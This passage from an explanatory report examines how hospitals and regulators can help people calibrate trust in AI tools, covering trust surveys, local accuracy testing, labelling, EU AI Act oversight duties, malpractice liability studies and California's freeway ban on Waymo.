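Users' own reports are poor evidence of whether any of these methods works. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. Each chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about it, including whether their trust matched its performance and whether they could judge when to trust it. People who found their system more explainable said they understood it better. Those who trusted their system more also felt better calibrated (a standardised association of 0.63), and those who felt better calibrated said they relied on it more (0.60).

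Rehman states that the survey measured perceived calibration. It did not record which systems people had chosen, so nobody could compare their trust with the systems' accuracy. The strong link between trust and perceived calibration is also a reason for caution. A person who has little trust in a poor system is as well calibrated as one who has a lot of trust in a good system. If people with more trust nearly always feel better calibrated, their answers may only reflect confidence in their own trust, including trust that is too high.

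In experiments that measured both, participants' opinions of the AI's help did not always match how well they performed. Behzad and colleagues' most useful displays did not change how well participants said they understood the AI or how much they said they trusted it. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists rated the formats as similarly helpful, although their accuracy differed by almost 10 points between the best and worst. In Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, advice with matching confidence improved accuracy ten times as much as advice with mismatched confidence, but participants rated it only slightly more useful on average (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale).

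Yet in the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 of the 57 healthcare studies that measured trust used questionnaires or similar self-reports. A hospital evaluating a new display should instead compare staff decisions with and without it, separating cases where the AI's advice was right from those where it was wrong. A higher overall acceptance rate could mean that staff were rejecting right advice less often or that they were accepting wrong advice more often.

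### Ranking the methods

The table lists the methods by how strong the evidence is that they improve decisions, strongest first. The last column ranks them by how much time they take, with 1 the quickest. Both rankings involve judgement, because the experiments used different tasks and few measured time.

| Method | Evidence that decisions improve | Extra time for the user | Time rank |
|---|---|---|---|
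| Handing over uncertain cases | Large trial of a related protocol, with one product | Can save time | 1 |
| Confidence for each case | Two experiments with the public, if confidence tracks correctness | Seconds per case | 3 |
| Performance on similar cases | One experiment, with an uncertain gain over the AI's answer alone | Seconds per case | 4 |
| Explanations | Many experiments with conflicting results | Half a minute or more per case | 6 |
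| User's judgement first | Less over-reliance in some experiments, but no consistent overall gain | As long as doing the task unaided | 8 |
| Second AI opinion | Mostly calculations from shared error rates | Time to resolve disagreements | 5 |
| Practice with feedback | Slow learning, and no direct test of practice alone | Perhaps hours for each product | 7 |
| Overall accuracy | No significant gain in one experiment | Seconds, once | 2 |

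The ranking of the evidence is less certain than it looks, because results vary so much with the task and the user. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI that supports clinicians' decisions and found that these tools help in some cases but not others, often for unclear reasons.

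A method with weak evidence can also be worth using if it takes little time. Overall accuracy is last in the table, but users can read it in seconds, and it could prevent a large mistake when two products differ by 30 points. Asking for the user's judgement first has slightly better evidence but takes so long that a hospital should probably keep it for cases where a missed error would be disastrous. For routine work, a sensible starting point is to display each product's logged accuracy, re-map its confidence, and have staff check every answer below the threshold. If a product's confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, staff should ignore it and use the product's record on that kind of case to decide whether to check the answer.

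## Testing, labelling and liability before an AI is used

A hospital can check far more of a product's answers than any one doctor can. If 30 doctors each verify ten of tool A's X-ray readings, none learns much alone, but together they have 300 verified cases. The hospital can then decide which products its staff may use and for which tasks, instead of leaving each doctor to guess. Institutions and regulators can take some measures that help people tell a reliable product from an unreliable one, but other measures only raise trust in AI generally, which does harm when the product is poor.

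### How many cases a local test needs

In a local test, an institution runs a product on its own cases and compares the answers with verified outcomes. If the product is right in a proportion p of n cases, then

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

If a tool is right in 95 of 100 test cases, its measured accuracy has a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points. The true accuracy will be within this margin of the test result about 19 times in 20. With 1,000 cases and the same measured accuracy, the margin is 1.4 points.

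The formula is only approximate when accuracy is close to 100%. If a tool got 95 out of 100 answers right, a better method gives a range of 89% to 98% for its true accuracy. If the threshold for accepting output unchecked is 90%, this test doesn't quite show that the tool meets it. A test with 950 right answers out of 1,000 would be enough, because the range is then 93.5% to 96.2%.

A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty about a tool's error rate. If the true rate is e, the tool's chance of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. A tool with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of getting 300 cases right in a row, so a perfect score on 300 cases can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence.

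| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed | Time at 50 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |

Local tests can measure ordinary accuracy well but are poor at finding rare, severe errors. A tool that recommends a fatal dose once in 1,000 cases has a 74% chance of getting through a 300-case test without making that error. If the supplier updates the tool every six months, a hospital can never finish a 20-month test on one version. The hospital can deliberately include dangerous cases, which may show that the tool can make a fatal error but not how often it will. The hospital should probably also have a safeguard that doesn't depend on the AI, such as a maximum dose in the prescribing software.

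A test with many patients may still be too small to measure how often an AI tool misses a disease, because only the patients who have the disease count. If 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the tool finds 19 of them, it has detected 95%, but its true detection rate could be anywhere from 76% to 99%.

After an update, the hospital can run the new version on the saved cases and see which answers changed. If 30 of 1,000 changed, staff need to review only those 30 to see whether the update helped or hurt on that set. The saved cases will gradually become less like current patients, so the hospital has to replace some of them each year. The hospital can also run two products on the same cases to see which is more accurate and how often both get the same case wrong.

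### Labels and model documentation

Many developers publish a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests. The card is of limited use to a doctor, because products built on the same model can differ in reliability.

A product label is more useful if it contains facts that users can compare. Tool A's label might read "Version 4, adult wrist X-rays, 950 of 1,000 correct at this hospital, tested in March, not tested on children". A doctor could compare that with tool B's label and see which tool to check. A label that says only "Clinically validated AI" gives the doctor nothing to compare, so it can only raise trust in a tool, however reliable the tool is.

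Labels that name the supplier and the underlying model could also limit the spread of distrust. In one experiment, telling people that algorithms came from different contractors removed most of the transference. But labels might not be enough, because accurate figures did not prevent the pull-down effect in the four-gauge experiment.

### Certification and approved-use lists

A certificate shows that a product passed a test, but not by how much. If the pass mark is 90%, a tool that is right 91% of the time gets the same certificate as one that is right 99% of the time. Users then have good reason to trust both more than an uncertified tool, but the certificate doesn't help them choose between the two.

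California's permits for driverless cars work in a similar way. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy its vehicles. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase and heavy ones 500,000. By the shortcut above, 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates higher than about one in 17,000 miles. Many Americans drive nearly that far in a year, and most don't crash every year. The mileage therefore proves little about crashes, and the permit depends much more on the other requirement, a "structured safety case" covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

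An approved-use list can be more informative than a certificate because the institution can write it for particular tasks. A hospital might let doctors accept tool A's readings of adult wrist X-rays if errors there do little enough harm, require a pharmacist to confirm every answer from tool B, and bar both tools from children's cases until someone has tested them on such cases. Doctors would then treat the two tools differently even if they had never thought about how accurate each one is. A list that only names approved products is much less informative, because a product can do most tasks well and still fail at one.

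### Monitoring and incident reports

Once staff depend on a product, the hospital can keep checking a random sample of its output, but small samples often miss changes in the error rate. Suppose tool A normally errs in 5% of cases, staff check 20 of its answers a week, and the hospital investigates whenever it finds eight or more errors in four weeks. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the hospital would detect the change in any one four-week period only 55% of the time. It would also have a false alarm in about 5% of periods when the rate had not changed.

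Monitoring helps users tell products apart only if the hospital reports the results for each one. If the hospital just announces that "we monitor all our AI tools", users are reassured about the bad tools as much as the good ones.

Incident reports can reveal severe errors that a random sample would almost never contain, but the number of reports is a poor measure of reliability. If product X has 40 reports from 100,000 uses and product Y has 8 from 2,000, Y's reported failure rate is ten times X's, even though X has more reports. People also report only the errors they notice. Readers may doubt all AI systems if a report describes only "an AI error", so a useful report names the product, version, task and cause to help them work out which other systems might have the same fault.

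### One scheme for clinical tools

*MDEF-AI* is a framework for judging how a clinical AI system affects decisions and patients once staff are using it. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, developed it from a review of 52 publications. They illustrate its six steps with a tool that warns an emergency department about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection:

1. Describe the setting. The department is under heavy time pressure, and its staff vary in experience.
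2. Measure the system's performance on local patients. The sepsis tool misses more cases in a group that was underrepresented in its training data.
3. Measure how staff use the output. Evaluators count how often staff accept wrong alerts, and how often they recheck a patient's vital signs when there is no alert.
4. Record how often staff document their own reasoning, with and without an alert.
5. Assess the results, including patients who deteriorated without an alert, and report the underrepresented group separately.
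6. Follow trust and rechecking for 12 months to see whether they drift.

The most useful part of Karraz and Shahin's work is its attention to what doctors infer when an AI raises no alert. They call the tendency to treat silence as evidence that a patient is safe, regardless of how often the system misses cases, "AI Omission Trust". Some reassurance is reasonable. Suppose 5% of patients have sepsis, and the tool detects 90% of cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients. If it stays silent, the chance that a patient has sepsis falls to 0.6%. But if it detects only 60% of cases in one group of patients, the chance in that group is still 2.3%, about four times as high, so a doctor who is equally reassured in both cases has misplaced trust.

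Karraz and Shahin argue that this problem is new to theory, that no prompt for independent judgement can interrupt it, and that existing incident reports can't detect the harm. The first two claims are too strong. The gauge experiments had already measured how much people relied on a silent aid, and Skitka and colleagues described errors of omission in 2000. A radiologist who had to record a reading of every image before seeing any AI result would also have to look at the images the AI passed as clear, although this takes time. The third claim is stronger, because a missed diagnosis may be recorded as the doctor's oversight with no mention of the AI. But a hospital can find such cases by comparing later diagnoses with the patients for whom the system raised no alert, as the fifth step in effect does.

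*MDEF-AI* evaluates one system at a time, so it helps users compare products only if the hospital applies the same measures to each and publishes the results. Most hospitals probably can't run a 12-month study of every tool. Karraz and Shahin present the framework as a set of propositions to test, and they have not shown that hospitals using it make fewer mistakes.

### What the law requires of human oversight

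Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the article forbids acting on a match, with some exceptions, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

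As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. That law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the part of the Act containing both articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The later date probably applies to much diagnostic software, because the Act generally treats it as part of a regulated medical device. The delay was partly meant to give companies time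 to obtain the technical standards that translate the requirements into working procedures.

Even when it applies, Article 14 may do little to help users tell products apart. Awareness of automation bias is a general caution, and a doctor who heeded it might check tools A and B equally. The trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed wrong advice. Article 13 of the same Act is more promising because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy, though it has the same postponed dates.

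An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts some uses of AI. With exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An organisation therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

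### Why doctors may be safer agreeing with the AI

A doctor who has good reason to overrule an AI may still fear a malpractice suit. Research with mock jurors suggests this fear is justified, as Bettelheim (2026) reported in November in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues published the study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

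More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists facing lawsuits. One had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the other had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version had no AI. In the other four, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told the AI's error rate. The table gives the published figures for the brain bleed.

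| What participants read | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer. Learning the AI's error rate made participants more lenient here too.

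It can be reasonable to judge a radiologist more harshly for ignoring a correct warning than for missing something nobody pointed out. But juries see a biased sample of the warnings that radiologists overrule. A radiologist who overrules 50 false alarms will not be in court over any of them, so jurors hear only about the warning that turned out to be right.

An earlier study found a similar pressure to agree. Healthcare IT News describes a survey in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios where an AI recommended a drug dose to a physician. According to *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice, especially when the AI recommended standard care, even if the dose turned out to be wrong and harmed the patient.

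These incentives are weaker for an unreliable product than for a reliable one, but still strong enough to cause unnecessary tests. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 100 warnings from each of two products, and the first product is right in 20 cases and the second in 2. If the radiologist overruled every warning, each missed abnormality led to a suit, and 73% of suits succeeded, the radiologist would lose about 15 suits with the first product and one or two with the second. Even one lost suit is serious for a doctor, while ordering a follow-up scan costs the doctor almost nothing. Many would therefore order all 100 scans for the second product, although 98 would be unnecessary. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

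Real trials might turn out differently, because mock jurors read a short summary, while real ones hear expert witnesses and deliberate with one another. There are also few precedents for malpractice cases involving AI. It is unclear, too, whether jurors would respond to how high an error rate is. Hearing any figure may make them more lenient towards a doctor who overruled the AI, because it reminds them that AI makes mistakes. In that case, publishing error rates would help doctors who overrule a very accurate product as much as doctors who overrule a poor one.

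How a hospital organises its work may also affect liability. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a follow-up study in which the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. Mock jurors sided with the plaintiff less often after an AI-assisted double read than after a single read. Bettelheim notes that doctors may not have time for the extra reading.

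In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A shield would reduce the pressure to follow a bad product, but it would also remove a reason to check if it covered doctors who accepted wrong advice without looking. The association's other proposals would do more to help doctors tell products apart. It wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, and to carry adequate liability insurance. If insurers charged more to cover products that fail more often, the suppliers would have a reason to improve them.

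### California's restriction on Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covered Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

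The DMV based its order on Waymo's record as well as these two events. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles after at least 13 entries into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*. After making changes, it gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. When the cars kept entering construction zones, the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, although the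 order applied only in California.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company counted 82% fewer injury crashes across 270 million driverless miles than for comparable human drivers. This is consistent with the DMV's finding, because a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be bad at recognising a closed lane. Waymo had also offered passengers freeway rides in California only since November 2025. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said that Waymo's software keeps changing, so the older miles may be weak evidence about today's cars.

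The order gave the public unusually specific information. It identified the company, the type of road and the fault, and it did not restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets. A passenger who followed the news closely could trust Waymo less on freeways without trusting it less elsewhere.

The order did not restrict other operators. Hall (2026) reports in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* that Amazon's Zoox began driving its own robotaxi in the city two weeks later. City officials welcomed Zoox's "measured, collaborative approach", although the city was already in a legal dispute with Waymo over noise and traffic at two charging lots, and a Waymo car had struck a nine-year-old near a school there in January, causing minor injuries.

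Zoox's launch shows that restricting one operator did not stop another from expanding, but it is weak evidence about public trust. Zoox had been testing in Los Angeles since spring 2025, so it had probably planned the launch well before the order. Its first passengers are employees and their friends and families, who are unlikely to be typical of the public. Fear of self-driving cars rose after the 2018 crashes, which suggests that distrust could still have spread to Zoox. A survey that asked people about each company before and after the order could have measured whether it did.

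Whether the DMV should look harder at other operators depends on why Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones. A fault in Waymo's own software would be little reason to doubt Zoox. But if temporary lane closures are hard for any driverless car to recognise, the agency should ask every operator for the same evidence before its cars carry passengers on freeways. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules the state already has for all operators. Companies must report more data, and they risk having their permits restricted or suspended if their cars enter an area that officials have closed during an emergency.
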